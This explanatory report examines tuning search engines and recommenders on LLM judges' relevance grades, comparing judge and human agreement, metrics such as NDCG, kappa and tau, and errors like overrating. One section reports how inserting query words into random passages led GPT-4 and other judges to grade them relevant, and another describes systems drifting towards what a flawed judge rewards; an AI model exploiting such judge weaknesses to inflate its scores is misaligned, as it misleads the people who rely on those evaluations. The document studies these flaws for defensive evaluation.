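# Why human-centred evaluation matters when search and recommendation systems are tuned on LLM judgments

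## What does it mean to tune search and recommendation with an LLM's judgments?

A search engine selects a few documents, products or apps from a very large collection and ranks them in response to a query. A recommender does much the same without a query, using what a person watched, bought or played before. To find out whether a change improved either kind of system, engineers for decades largely paid people to grade the results. Increasingly, they use a large language model (LLM) instead, called an LLM judge. Its grades, called relevance labels, are often whole numbers from 0 for a useless item to 3 for an ideal one. Tuning a system on the LLM's judgments means changing the system so that its results get better grades from the judge.

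Whether a system tuned on an LLM's judgments keeps serving its users depends a good deal on where in the system those judgments are used.

### A query and a row of films

The query *hubble telescope achievements* comes from a 2004 test set from TREC, where the US standards institute NIST compares research teams' search systems on shared queries. Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* that the searcher wanted pages about the telescope's scientific achievements, not pages that discuss only its shortcomings and repairs.

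A search system handles such a query in three stages. First, retrieval cuts the collection to a shortlist using a quick and fairly crude method, often plain word matching. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, 2025) reduces 8.8 million passages to 100 this way. An article about the telescope's faulty mirror will probably make the shortlist, since it shares so much vocabulary with the pages the searcher wants. Next, a slower, more accurate model called the ranker scores each candidate against the query and sorts them, which should place the mirror article lower. Finally, the system displays the top few results with titles and snippets.

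A Netflix homepage recommends titles without a search query. *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment* (Ziabari, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes a viewer who had recently been watching light-hearted, inspiring titles and whose homepage offered a row of films with romantic and comic tones. A recommender typically retrieves titles by turning the viewer's history and every title into lists of numbers, then fetching the titles whose numbers are closest to the viewer's. Ranking then determines which titles fill the row and how high the row appears. The homepage displays the rows in a stack that the viewer scrolls down. Ziabari and colleagues, who work at Netflix, count a row as a "play" if the viewer plays a film from it and every row above it as a "skip", including the romantic and comic row in this example.

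Many people could judge whether a page lists Hubble's discoveries, but only the person who was shown a row of films could judge whether it was a good suggestion for that evening.

### What the judge reads and returns

Thomas and colleagues, who work on Microsoft's Bing search engine, used the company's in-house version of GPT-4 to grade pages for the Hubble query. In the fullest version of their prompt, they tell the model that it is a search quality rater and give it a scale: 2 for a highly relevant page, 1 for a partly helpful one, and 0 for a page that should never appear for this query. They ask it to imagine writing a report on the topic, then give it the query, the searcher's longer description of the need, and the text of one web page. Finally, they break the task into steps: consider the intent behind the search, score how well the content matches it, score how trustworthy the page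 is, and decide on an overall grade. The model returns only a line of machine-readable scores, for instance 2 for match, 1 for trust and 1 overall, and the overall grade becomes the label.

*UMBRELA* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) rebuilt this judge as open-source software using OpenAI's GPT-4o. It grades a passage 0 if it has nothing to do with the query, 1 if it is related but doesn't answer it, 2 if it contains some answer that is unclear or buried in other material, and 3 if it is devoted to the query and contains the exact answer. The procedure is now available off the shelf. *Judgments*, a documentation page for the open-source search engine OpenSearch, provides a ready-made prompt for grading products and an example list of judgments, in which five products for the query *red dress* are graded 3, 2, 2, 0 and 1.

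A judge of recommendations needs the person in the prompt as well as the item. The one at Netflix, built on Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, reads four things:

- the task instructions;
- the row of films;
- the context of the session, such as the time and the device;
- the viewer's history as a dated list of titles, with how long the viewer watched each.

The LLM judge returns either a bare "Yes" or "No", or brief reasoning followed by "Play" or "Skip", depending on the template. In *LLM-as-a-Judge for Reliable and Explainable Offline Evaluation in Top-K Recommendation* (2026), the judge first summarises the user's tastes, then writes one sentence on why an item does or does not fit them, and then gives a score. It is instructed to reject by default, because LLMs tend to approve too many items.

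All these judges work from text that somebody chose to give them. The Hubble prompt can include a careful statement of what the searcher meant because TREC's assessors wrote one. Ordinary search queries come without one, and Thomas and colleagues expect their labels to be less accurate on those queries.

### Four jobs for a judge

An LLM judge's grades can be used in several ways, which differ in how strongly they push a system towards output the judge grades highly. This report uses "optimisation pressure" to mean that push, where something changes because the change earns a higher grade.

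**Scoring finished systems.** In 2024, TREC used UMBRELA to grade the results teams submitted and ranked the systems by those grades. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (2024) covers 301 queries, with some 360 passages to grade for each. Such a ranking puts no pressure on systems to suit the judge unless people act on it, but they do. A product team that tries forty variants of its ranker and ships the one the judge scores highest has tuned the ranker to the judge, slowly and by hand, and fast grading makes it easy to try forty more. Thomas and colleagues reasonably count it as a benefit that fast labels help Bing's engineers try more things, though each extra try also adds a little pressure to suit the judge.

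An LLM judge can be used to **write training labels**. It grades a large set of examples once, and the ranker learns to reproduce the grades. *Scaling Search Relevance* (Christakopoulou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes how Apple did this for the App Store, using a 3-billion-parameter in-house model, trained on human grades, to write millions of labels for pairs of queries and apps. Training directly rewards the ranker for matching the judge, including its mistakes. Two things limit this effect. The labels stay fixed, so the ranker cannot be rewarded for finding new items that the judge would overrate. Apple's ranker also learns from clicks, downloads and human grades, which dilutes the judge's influence.

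**An LLM can also reorder results directly** while the user waits. Balog and colleagues describe the common methods. One asks the model whether each passage answers the query and sorts passages by how strongly the model favours "yes". Another shows the model two passages at a time, asks which is more relevant, and sorts passages by the share of comparisons they win. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports a live test in April and May of that year, in which an LLM reordered property listings for half the users of a conversational search assistant. No model is trained in this process, but sorting by an LLM's judgments is still a form of optimisation, so any candidate the LLM overrates rises to the top. The damage is limited to the shortlist, because the LLM can promote only what retrieval has already found.

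An LLM's judgments can supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces outputs, receives a score for each, and shifts towards whatever scored well. *RecGPT-V2 Technical Report* (2025) calls its version "Judge-as-a-Reward". A panel of LLM evaluators grades outputs on separate qualities, a senior reviewer model combines the grades into a rating of superior, average or bad, and a smaller reward model learns to reproduce that rating. The resulting reward is used to train two parts of a shopping recommender: the part that predicts descriptive tags for items a user may want, and the part that writes a short explanation beside each item. It isn't used to train the final ranker. *S-GRec* (2026) uses an LLM judge's preferences in training the recommender itself.

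Of the four, reinforcement learning generally pushes a model hardest towards high scores from the judge, because the model keeps producing new outputs for the judge to grade, including outputs unlike any that people tested the judge on. How hard it pushes also depends a good deal on how the reward is designed. For RecGPT-V2's tags, the main reward is accuracy, meaning how many product categories the tags cover out of those the user interacted with. The reward drops to zero if the judge's score falls below a threshold, but a higher score above the threshold adds nothing. For the explanations, the judge's score is the main reward, and a higher score always adds more.

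### Why people did the grading, and why teams looked elsewhere

The traditional way to test a search system is with a test collection, which consists of a fixed set of documents, a set of queries, and human grades of which documents suit which queries. Its main advantage is that anyone with a new ranker can reuse the same grades to score it without hiring anybody. People supplied the grades because relevance means relevance to a person, and no machine could read well enough to replace them.

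Nobody can grade every document for every query, so organisers merge the top results from each participating system into a pool and have assessors grade those. Evaluators then usually treat anything outside the pool as irrelevant. Even with pooling, assessors have a lot to read. *Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) describes TREC-8, a round held in 1999 with 50 queries and 129 systems. Assessors had more than 86,000 documents to grade, which took over 700 hours and cost about $15,000, or roughly half a minute and 17 cents per document.

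Clicks and purchases require no extra collection effort, but they are not enough. Christakopoulou and colleagues point out that rare queries attract too little traffic to give a reliable signal. In recommendation, feedback is also slow. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (2026) explains that user satisfaction is not directly observable and appears only in sparse, noisy behaviour over days or weeks.

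The first effect of LLMs was to make judgments cheaper. In February 2023, Faggioli and colleagues had GPT-3.5 regrade an entire TREC pool of 10,828 passages for $111.90, or about a cent each. An earlier project of similar scope had paid people 25 cents a judgment. Thomas and colleagues report that at Bing, GPT-4 labels cost a twentieth as much as labels from typical crowd workers. GPT-4 also produced ten times as many labels in the same time and returned them within minutes or hours. Since late 2022, Bing has used LLMs alongside expert human labellers for most of its offline measurement, which is done without live users.

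Some newer tasks produce too much output for people to grade. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes experiments at Netflix that produced hundreds of thousands of distinct explanations a week, any of which might have reached a subscriber.

### Three measures

Grades on single items have to add up to a verdict on a whole list, and the usual tool is NDCG, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain. It runs from 0 to 1 and rewards a system for placing highly graded items near the top. Each item contributes its grade divided by a discount, log2(rank + 1), which grows further down the list. The sum is the list's DCG. Dividing it by the DCG of the same items in the best possible order gives NDCG. (NDCG@10 counts only the first ten results.)

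Suppose a ranker returns three results, and both people and a lenient LLM judge grade them.

| Rank | Discount | People's grade | Judge's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.58 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 0 | 2 |

DCG is 2/1 + 3/1.58 + 0/2 = 3.89 using the people's grades. The best order would put the result graded 3 first, giving a DCG of 3/1 + 2/1.58 + 0/2 = 4.26, so NDCG is 3.89/4.26, or about 0.91. The list is already in the best order according to the judge's grades, so NDCG using those grades is 1.00.

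Swapping the first two results would raise the NDCG based on people's grades to 1.00 but leave the NDCG based on the judge's grades unchanged. An engineer who watched only the judge's score would see no reason to make the swap, which matters more than the score being inflated. The judge's score doesn't change because the judge gave the same grade to a good result and a better one. If it had only been generous, adding the same amount to every grade, the swap would still have raised its score.

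Cohen's kappa measures how often two graders agree on individual items, corrected for chance. It is calculated as (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the share of items on which they agree and p_e is the share on which they would agree by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. In early 2023 Faggioli and colleagues compared GPT-3.5 with TREC's assessors on 1,000 documents, half of which the assessors had marked relevant. GPT-3.5's judgments matched the assessors' on 689. With an even split, chance alone would give 500 matches, so kappa is (0.689 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or 0.38, which is much lower than the raw agreement of 69 per cent.

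Kendall's tau compares two orderings, such as rankings of search systems based on human grades and on an LLM's grades. It is the number of pairs of systems that the two rankings place in the same order, minus the number they place in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Four systems make six pairs, so a single disagreement gives (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Without ties, the share of pairs ordered differently is (1 − tau)/2, so a tau of 0.90 means disagreement on one pair in twenty. A judge can score poorly on kappa but well on tau because mistakes on single items may cancel out over many queries.

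### The argument for keeping people in the loop

van den Burg, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Black-box Language Models with Human Judgments*, give the short statement of the worry. They work at Amazon, and they observe that the systems which teams build and improve with LLM judgments are "ultimately designed for human use", so the judgments need to match people's closely if the systems are to stay human-centred. Set out in steps, with the part about checking made explicit, the argument runs:

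1. Search engines and recommenders exist to serve the people who use them.
2. Optimising a system against a judge moves the system towards whatever that judge rewards.
3. LLM judges grade differently from people.
4. So a team that tunes on an LLM judge must align the judge with people, and must also check the tuned system with people.

Here, an aligned judge is an LLM that someone has adjusted until its grades match a stated human signal, such as expert labels or users' choices. Checking with people means human-centred evaluation, which measures a system by the judgments, behaviour or reported satisfaction of the people it serves. Much of the case for checking comes from Balog and colleagues, who regard an LLM judge as a noisy and possibly biased indicator that is useful for deciding which variants deserve a more expensive test with people. They hold that live evaluation with real users gives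 the most faithful picture of how well a system works.

Premise 1 is a claim about purpose, so no experiment will settle it, and it can be disputed. RecGPT-V2, for example, allocates the slots in its feed to maximise revenue, with users' long-term engagement as a further aim. Anyone who thinks a shopping feed exists to sell things can reject the premise and ask only for a judge that predicts sales. They would still have to check the judge against human behaviour, in this case purchases.

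Premise 2 is nearly true by definition about the direction in which a system moves. How far it moves is an empirical question, and the answer depends on the judge's role, the other training signals, and details such as RecGPT-V2's threshold.

Premise 3 is empirical, and whether it is true can change with the model, the prompt and the year. On 27 queries at TREC in 2024, UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, was more lenient than human assessors: it gave the lowest grade to an average of 108 passages per query, while the assessors gave it to 172 from the same pools. The GPT-4 judge of Thomas and colleagues was stricter than TREC's assessors. With its best prompt, it marked 44 per cent of a sample "not relevant", while the assessors had marked 33 per cent. The evidence from van den Burg and colleagues comes from language tasks such as grading translations, so it bears on search and recommendation only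 indirectly. Not every difference is the judge's mistake. For the query *what is the daily life of thai people*, a TREC assessor gave the top grade to a passage about the colours of the Thai flag. GPT-4o gave it a 0, and Upadhyay and colleagues agreed with GPT-4o.

The short statement leaves out an empirical claim that the conclusion needs, which is that the differences include systematic error. Systematic error recurs with some feature of the items, so a ranker can learn it, while random errors mostly cancel out. Faggioli and colleagues note that human assessors constantly disagree, and that this usually doesn't undermine an evaluation unless the disagreement has a systematic cause. When a judge's errors are systematic, tuning can produce drift, a growing gap between the judge's score for a system and the system's value to people. Drift can occur even if that value only stops rising while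 the score continues to climb.

The best reply to the argument is that hired human graders have the same fault. Thomas and colleagues give the example of assessors who don't realise that a searcher wants to reach a particular website. Such assessors never reward a system for finding the site, and buying more labels from them will not help. In practice, a team must often choose between an LLM and graders like these, and at Bing the LLM came closer to what real searchers wanted. On that basis Thomas and colleagues concluded in 2024 that over-fitting to the LLM's quirks was not yet a problem, though they thought it might become one as LLMs took on more of the ranking. They could compare the LLM with the graders only because they had collected preferences from real searchers.

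## How closely do LLM judges agree with people about search results?

LLM judges and people have mostly agreed only modestly on individual grades (measured by kappa). They have often agreed closely on which search systems are better (measured by tau), especially when some systems were much better than others.

### How wrong grades can give the right ranking

Faggioli and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 often disagreed with TREC's assessors about individual passages but ranked submissions in a similar order. When they had it regrade a TREC pool in February 2023, it marked as relevant only 1,433 of the 3,427 passages that the assessors had marked relevant. It also marked as relevant 1,262 passages that the assessors had rejected. Kappa was 0.26. They then used GPT-3.5's grades to score the 63 sets of results that teams had submitted. The resulting order was close to the official one, with a tau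 of 0.86 for NDCG@10 and the same submission in first place.

Averaging explains much of this. Suppose one system is better than another by 0.05 on NDCG, and the judge's mistakes typically shift the measured difference on a query by 0.2 in either direction. On a single query, the judge's grades will put the better system ahead only about 60 per cent of the time. Over 27 queries the mistakes partly cancel, so the typical shift in the average difference falls to about 0.04 (0.2 divided by the square root of 27) and the better system comes out ahead about 90 per cent of the time. The TREC 2024 data fit this pattern. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* reports that the system rankings from UMBRELA and the human assessors had an average tau of 0.553 on individual queries, but 0.890 when scores were averaged over all the queries.

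Averaging only helps with mistakes that vary from query to query. If a judge consistently overrates the results of one type of system, adding queries won't fix the ranking. A judge that overrates every system equally can still rank them well, because the error doesn't change their order. Averaging also isn't enough when systems are close in quality. With a true difference of 0.01 instead of 0.05, the judge in the example would pick the better system only about 60 per cent of the time, even with 27 queries.

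### The early results, 2023 and 2024

Later in 2023, Thomas and colleagues reported much closer agreement on grades, using GPT-4 and longer prompts. They compared GPT-4's grades with those of TREC's assessors on 3,000 documents from the 2004 test set, and kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.64 depending on the prompt. Asking for separate scores for topic and trustworthiness before the overall grade raised kappa by 0.21 on average, while asking the model to imitate several raters lowered it by 0.13. Kappa still varied from 0.50 to 0.72 across 42 seemingly equivalent rewordings of the best prompt, so any single figure for GPT-4's agreement with people depends considerably on the prompt's wording. On rankings of 110 submissions, tau was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the metric.

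Their more important test, at Bing, compared graders with the searchers themselves. Bing had collected about 2.5 million pairs of results in which the person who ran the search had rated one result above the other. Most of these people were employees and contractors doing their normal searches, and some were members of the public. A grader was accurate on a pair if it scored the searcher's preferred result higher. Compared with typical crowd workers, the best crowd workers were 19 per cent more accurate, Microsoft employees 24 per cent, and GPT-4 28 per cent.

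This is strong evidence for one carefully prepared judge. Thomas and colleagues used the prompt that had done best in their private experiments, so the result doesn't apply to an LLM with an untested prompt. They also published only relative accuracy, so readers can't tell how often GPT-4 was wrong.

*A Large-Scale Study* tested UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, at TREC in 2024. UMBRELA reached a tau of 0.89 with human assessors across 75 submissions. The queries were new, so GPT-4o could not have learned the assessors' answers in training. The study concluded that UMBRELA's judgments could replace fully manual ones for measuring how well submissions perform overall. It also found no clear benefit from having people refine the LLM's work.

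### The top of the table

Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, disputed that conclusion using the same data. When they recomputed tau for only the systems ranked highest by the human grades, it fell from 0.89 over all 75 systems to 0.51 among the top 20 and 0.56 among the top 15. At 0.51, the LLM and human rankings differ on the order of about one pair of systems in four. UMBRELA's top system was fifth in the assessors' ranking, and the assessors' top system was sixth in UMBRELA's.

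The weak systems had inflated the overall figure, because any reasonable judge can tell a very bad system from a good one, and each of those easy comparisons counts as an agreement. Seventy-five systems make 2,775 pairs, and a tau of 0.89 means that the LLM and people disagree about which system is better in about 153 of them. The top 20 systems make 190 pairs, and a tau of 0.51 means disagreement on about 47. Pairs within the top 20 are therefore 7 per cent of all pairs but account for about 30 per cent of the disagreements.

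The top-ranked systems matter most for tuning, because a team improving a ranker is usually comparing close variants of a system that already works well. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) warns, based on the recomputation, that automatic judgments may be unreliable for comparing systems near the state of the art.

It is harder to say how much of the drop is due to the LLM. People graded results for only 27 of the 301 queries, and Clarke and Dietz note that some of the differences could be statistical noise. Tau between two groups of human assessors would also fall if it were computed on only the top 20 systems, since those systems are close together. The TREC 2024 study had no second set of human grades, so it couldn't measure how large that fall would be. The recomputation undermines the claim that UMBRELA can replace human assessors for ranking the top systems, but it doesn't show that a second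 team of assessors would have done much better.

Other evidence suggests that LLM grades are unreliable for close comparisons. Faggioli and colleagues could statistically distinguish 74 per cent of pairs of submissions on NDCG@10 with human grades and 69 per cent with GPT-3.5's grades, so some real differences probably went undetected. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2024), in *Limitations of Automatic Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, found the opposite problem, a very high rate of statistically significant differences that human grades did not support. A team tuning a ranker on such grades could ship changes that do nothing for users.

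*Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2025) raises an objection that would hold even with unlimited queries. Soboroff, who also co-authored the TREC 2024 study, argues that if an LLM's judgments are treated as the correct answers, no system can score better than that LLM. When a new ranker recognises a good document that the judge misses, the ranker is marked wrong. This matters little while rankers are much worse than the judge, but it matters more as they catch up.

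### How much people disagree with one another

These figures mean little unless we know how well people agree with each other. Thomas and colleagues gathered several earlier results. Two groups of trained TREC assessors grading the same documents reached a kappa of 0.52. Crowd workers regrading TREC documents reached between 0.24 and 0.52, and workers in a supervised lab reached 0.58. In one experiment, assessors who saw a document a second time repeated their earlier grade only 52 per cent of the time. By this standard, GPT-3.5's 0.26 in 2023 was poor, and GPT-4's 0.64 with its best prompt was at least as good as agreement between two people, although the figures come from different documents.

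The standard for ranking systems is higher. Faggioli and colleagues cite a tau of 0.90 between rankings based on two sets of human grades, and Thomas and colleagues cite 0.94 from a related experiment. The LLMs' values were slightly lower, at 0.86 and 0.89.

People who know a subject well can still disagree about relevance. *NormasTCU* (Fernandes, Castro and colleagues, 2026) reports how four auditors at Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts graded 812 pairs of queries and documents from the court's own rules, on a scale from 0 to 2. All the auditors who graded a pair gave the same grade in 54 per cent of cases, but in 18 per cent one auditor gave a 0 and another gave a 2. The query *regimento interno* (rules of procedure) shows how this can happen. The court and its training institute each have rules of procedure, and several later acts amend both. One careful auditor might accept all of these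 documents, while another equally careful one might accept only the court's own rules and give its amendments partial credit.

### Comparisons from 2026

In February 2026, Fernandes and colleagues had three LLMs (GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and the Brazilian model Sabiazinho-4) grade the same 812 pairs. They measured agreement with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. Agreement ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 between two auditors, and from 0.32 to 0.53 between an LLM and an auditor. The LLMs agreed with each other more than with people, at 0.63 to 0.91, which suggests that they share some of their errors.

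They then ranked 15 search systems using each set of grades and compared each ranking with a reference ranking based on the auditors' average grades. The table shows tau for NDCG@10 and for mean reciprocal rank (MRR), which depends only on how high the first relevant document appears. The ranges for the LLMs cover two prompts.

| Grades from | Pairs left ungraded | Tau, NDCG@10 | Tau, MRR |
|---|---|---|---|
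| Auditor 1 | 7 | 0.94 | 0.92 |
| Auditor 2 | 99 | 0.54 | 0.79 |
| Auditor 3 | 7 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| Auditor 4 | 87 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 0.90–0.92 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.83–0.85 |
| Sabiazinho-4 | 0 | 0.87–0.92 | 0.94 |

Fernandes and colleagues suggest that a team that can afford only one human grader may get a more stable ranking from an LLM. The table partly supports this. On NDCG@10, the two auditors who did much worse than the LLMs were the two who had skipped many pairs, and missing grades can distort a ranking. The two who graded nearly everything did as well as the best LLMs. But on MRR, GPT-5-mini and Sabiazinho-4 came closer to the reference than any single auditor, even though the auditors had the advantage of their own grades being part of the reference.

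The LLMs whose grades were closest to the auditors' did not always rank the systems best. DeepSeek-V3.2's grades were the closest, with an average error of 0.46 to 0.48 points, compared with 0.64 to 0.66 for Sabiazinho-4, but Sabiazinho-4 ranked the systems at least as well as DeepSeek-V3.2 with either prompt. The metric also mattered. When Fernandes and colleagues scored systems by the number of relevant documents in the top ten, no LLM's ranking reached a tau of 0.90 with the reference.

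Fernandes and Pereira (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval*, tested a newer kind of judge on these documents and three other collections. Jev, which TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026, reads text but can only choose among preset answers, which makes it cheap to run. It matched the reference grade exactly on 53 to 65 per cent of pairs, but LLMs had written the reference grades for two of the four collections, so this is only partly a comparison with people. On the two collections that experts had graded, tau was between 0.90 and 0.93.

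These high figures don't refute Clarke and Dietz's objection. Fernandes and colleagues chose their 15 systems to vary in quality, not to represent the state of the art, and eight of them are the same word-matching method with different settings. Fernandes and Pereira reused those 15 systems for one of their two comparisons.

Mansour, Culpepper and colleagues (2026) found a less favourable result for podcasts in *Revisiting Human-vs-LLM judgments using the TREC Podcast Track*. GPT-4o and four smaller open models regraded 18,284 pairs of queries and two-minute podcast segments from TREC's 2020 and 2021 rounds. Tau with the official ranking was between 0.79 and 0.85 for 2020, but between 0.41 and 0.62 for 2021, with the same models and prompt. The official 2021 winner fell four to six places, depending on the model. Checking a judge only on the 2020 data would not have revealed the weaker agreement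 in 2021.

None of the judges in these comparisons is among the strongest models of late 2026, so the results may understate what a judge can do now.

### Errors that recur

The best documented systematic error is overrating, where the LLM gives a higher grade than people do. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, measured it in four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen 3). Using variations of UMBRELA's prompt, they had the models grade passages that TREC's assessors had graded in 2019 and 2020. Depending on the model and the year, the LLM graded 45 to 67 per cent of passages too high and 5 to 12 per cent too low. Most of the errors were mild, such as giving a 1 or a 2 to an irrelevant passage.

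The models' confidence didn't help identify these mistakes. Qwen, the most accurate of the four, gave its own grade an average probability of 0.977 on the 2019 passages it correctly called relevant and 0.976 on those it wrongly called relevant. If a judge is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right, a team can't catch its errors by sending only the low-confidence cases to people.

Larger models also overrate documents, though how much depends on the model and the prompt. All three LLMs that Fernandes and colleagues tested gave higher ratings than the auditors on average. With its simpler prompt, GPT-5-mini gave a 1 or a 2 to 175 of the 360 documents that every auditor had rejected. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025) tested nine models in mid-2024 on a set of passages. Assessors had judged 33 per cent of the passages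 relevant, while GPT-4 labelled 31 per cent relevant with one prompt and 57 per cent with another.

Some LLM judges are stricter than people. In *It Takes Two to Probe, Thousands to Retrieve* (2026), OpenAI's o3 matched images with captions, and on one set it missed about a third of the pairs that the human expert accepted. GPT-4 was also stricter than TREC's assessors in the tests by Thomas and colleagues. Overrating is common enough that a team should expect it, but the team still has to check its own judge against human ratings.

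Overrating would do little harm to rankings if it affected all documents equally, but Alaofi and colleagues showed that it depends partly on the words in the document. Passages that LLMs wrongly called relevant often contained the words of the query, so they tested the effect by inserting queries at random points in passages of 100 random words, for which the correct grade was always 0. With the most basic prompt, GPT-4 gave about 26 per cent of these passages the top grade. Inserting queries into real passages that both the LLM and the assessors had rejected raised the grade more often, but usually only to 1.

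GPT-4o did much better on this test, especially with the random words, so newer models may have largely overcome the crudest form of the problem. A subtler form remained. Real passages that GPT-4o wrongly called relevant contained, on average, 81 per cent of the query's words, compared with 74 per cent for passages it correctly accepted and 71 per cent for those it correctly rejected. This is only a correlation, and matching words can mislead people too, but it is consistent with shared vocabulary raising GPT-4o's grades.

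Yu and colleagues tested whether LLM judges respond to a query's words or its meaning by adding one sentence to the start of irrelevant passages. For the query *do goldfish grow*, one version of the sentence answered the question without using its words, explaining that "these orange cyprinids" keep getting bigger. Another used "goldfish" and "grow" as an example of word grouping, without answering the question. A third repeated the query. Repeating the query led Gemma to give most of the irrelevant passages the top grade, while Mistral and Qwen were fairly robust. Passages with the reworded answer usually got a 1 or a 2. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign that the models undervalue meaning, but a 2 seems right for a passage with one useful sentence and a lot of unrelated text.

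Standard agreement scores can miss errors caused by query words inserted into a passage. Alaofi and colleagues found that the basic prompt did well on kappa but was much more vulnerable to inserted query words than the other prompts. Few ordinary test passages are stuffed with query words, so a judge can fail badly on such passages and still agree with people overall.

The same error may also explain some of the podcast results. Mansour and colleagues observed that LLM grades seemed to favour systems based on word matching. With Mistral's grades, BM25, a standard word-matching system, rose from 18th place to 9th in the 2021 round. They regard this as an initial analysis. If it is right, averaging over queries can't remove this error.

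### When the assessor is the one who is wrong

A disagreement between an LLM and an assessor doesn't show which one is wrong. In 11.4 per cent of all query-segment pairs in the 2021 podcast data, the assessor gave a 0 while all five LLMs gave at least a 2. In 2020, this happened in only 2.5 per cent of pairs. The models and prompt were the same in both years, so the difference probably came from the queries or assessors.

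Mansour and colleagues asked three search researchers to independently grade 22 of the pairs with the largest disagreements. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The researchers' agreement with the LLMs' majority grade was between 0.71 and 0.86. The researchers' agreement with the TREC assessors was between −0.55 and −0.77, so the two groups tended to give opposite grades. This is a very small sample of extreme cases, and TREC's assessors could also listen to the audio. Still, it suggests that many of the LLMs' apparent errors on this data were really errors by the one assessor who graded each topic.

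Clarke and Dietz would still object that only people can supply a gold standard, because relevance means usefulness to a person with a task. That is a good reason to trust the searcher, but a weaker one to trust an assessor who has to guess what the searcher wanted. Faggioli and colleagues also point out that if human grades are correct by definition, nobody can discover that an LLM has become better than the graders. Bing's ratings from searchers offer a way around this problem.

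## Can an LLM judge what one particular person would like?

LLM judges have been mediocre at predicting what one person will like, even in studies where they ranked whole recommenders in much the same order as people did. Training a judge on people's actual choices considerably improves its predictions about individuals.

### A question without a query

When a TREC assessor and an LLM disagree about whether a web page is relevant to a query, a third person can read the query and the page and decide which judgment they agree with, but only the viewer can settle a disagreement about whether they would like a recommended film.

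In *Evaluating Podcast Recommendations with Profile-Aware LLM-as-a-Judge*, Fabbri, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain the difference between judging search results and judging recommendations using what they call a content hypothesis, a statement of what the person is after. A search query provides one, but a judge of recommendations has to work it out from past behaviour, which is often ambiguous. Someone who stops a podcast after ten minutes may have disliked it, been only mildly curious, or got distracted.

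A person's rating history can also be very long. Penha, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM-judges Align with Human Relevance in Cranfield-style Recommender Evaluation?*, worked with people who had rated 1,425 films on average, including one who had rated 8,496. The researchers add that recommenders rely heavily on knowing what is currently popular and which items tend to appeal to the same people, and that an LLM may know little about either.

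A common workaround is to replace the missing query with a written description of the listener's taste. Fabbri and colleagues at Spotify have an LLM turn 90 days of listening into a short profile, and the judge then checks episodes against it. *Explainable Recommendations at Scale* (2026) describes a similar approach at YouTube Music, where an LLM judge scores how well an artist fits a written description of a group of artists the listener likes. After engineers used the judge's feedback to revise their prompts, 74.4 per cent of recommendations passed. That figure measures how well the artists fit the descriptions, but a listener can still dislike an artist who fits perfectly.

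*ConvApparel* (Meshi, Balog and colleagues, 2026) tested how well an outsider can tell what a person felt while using a chatbot. The Google researchers paid 897 people to shop for clothes with two chatbots, one helpful and one deliberately bad. After each task, the shoppers reviewed the conversation and reported how they had felt at each turn. An LLM judge and a group of human strangers then tried to infer those feelings from the conversation. The LLM's satisfaction ratings correlated weakly with the shoppers' own (tau of about 0.17), as did the strangers' (about 0.16). The LLM and the strangers agreed with each other much more closely (0.58).

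An LLM judge's ratings can therefore agree fairly well with human annotators' ratings even when neither set reflects much of how the user felt. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Evaluating System Responses in Conversational Music Recommendation* (Doh, Sguerra and colleagues, 2026) collected 400 ratings from 20 experts on 20 conversations in which a chatbot recommended music. The experts rated how personalised the replies were and how well they explained the recommendations. LLM judges showed "moderate positive alignment" with the experts and did better than metrics that compare a reply with a reference answer. This is evidence that LLMs can recognise a reply that looks well personalised, which is useful for improving a chatbot's writing. But the experts weren't the listeners, so the study doesn't show whether the listeners enjoyed the music.

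### One history, two arguments

In August 2026, Ziabari and colleagues showed that a viewing history can support opposite predictions. They took rows of films that Netflix viewers had either played from or skipped. For each row, they told a highly capable LLM to argue from the viewer's history both that the viewer would play something and that the viewer would skip the row.

This produced 1,246 pairs of arguments. Ziabari and colleagues discarded a pair if, in either argument, the LLM had misdescribed a film, made up something the viewer had watched, or given the viewer a trait that the history didn't support. In the remaining 960 pairs (77 per cent), the LLM had argued for both outcomes without any of these errors. The researchers call this "bidirectional rationalization".

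In 916 of the 960 pairs, the disagreement came down to one or more of four trade-offs that recommender designers already know well:

- whether to go by what the viewer has watched lately or by their long-term taste;
- whether to consider all of the viewer's tastes or concentrate on one of them;
- whether the viewer prefers popular titles or more unusual ones;
- whether the viewer will try something new or stay with what they know.

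The row of romantic and comic films illustrates the trade-off between recent and long-term taste. The argument for "play" was that the viewer had recently been watching light-hearted, inspiring titles. The argument for "skip" was that the viewer strongly preferred highly emotional romance and drama, and so would want something more intense. Both are reasonable readings of the same history, and the viewer skipped the row.

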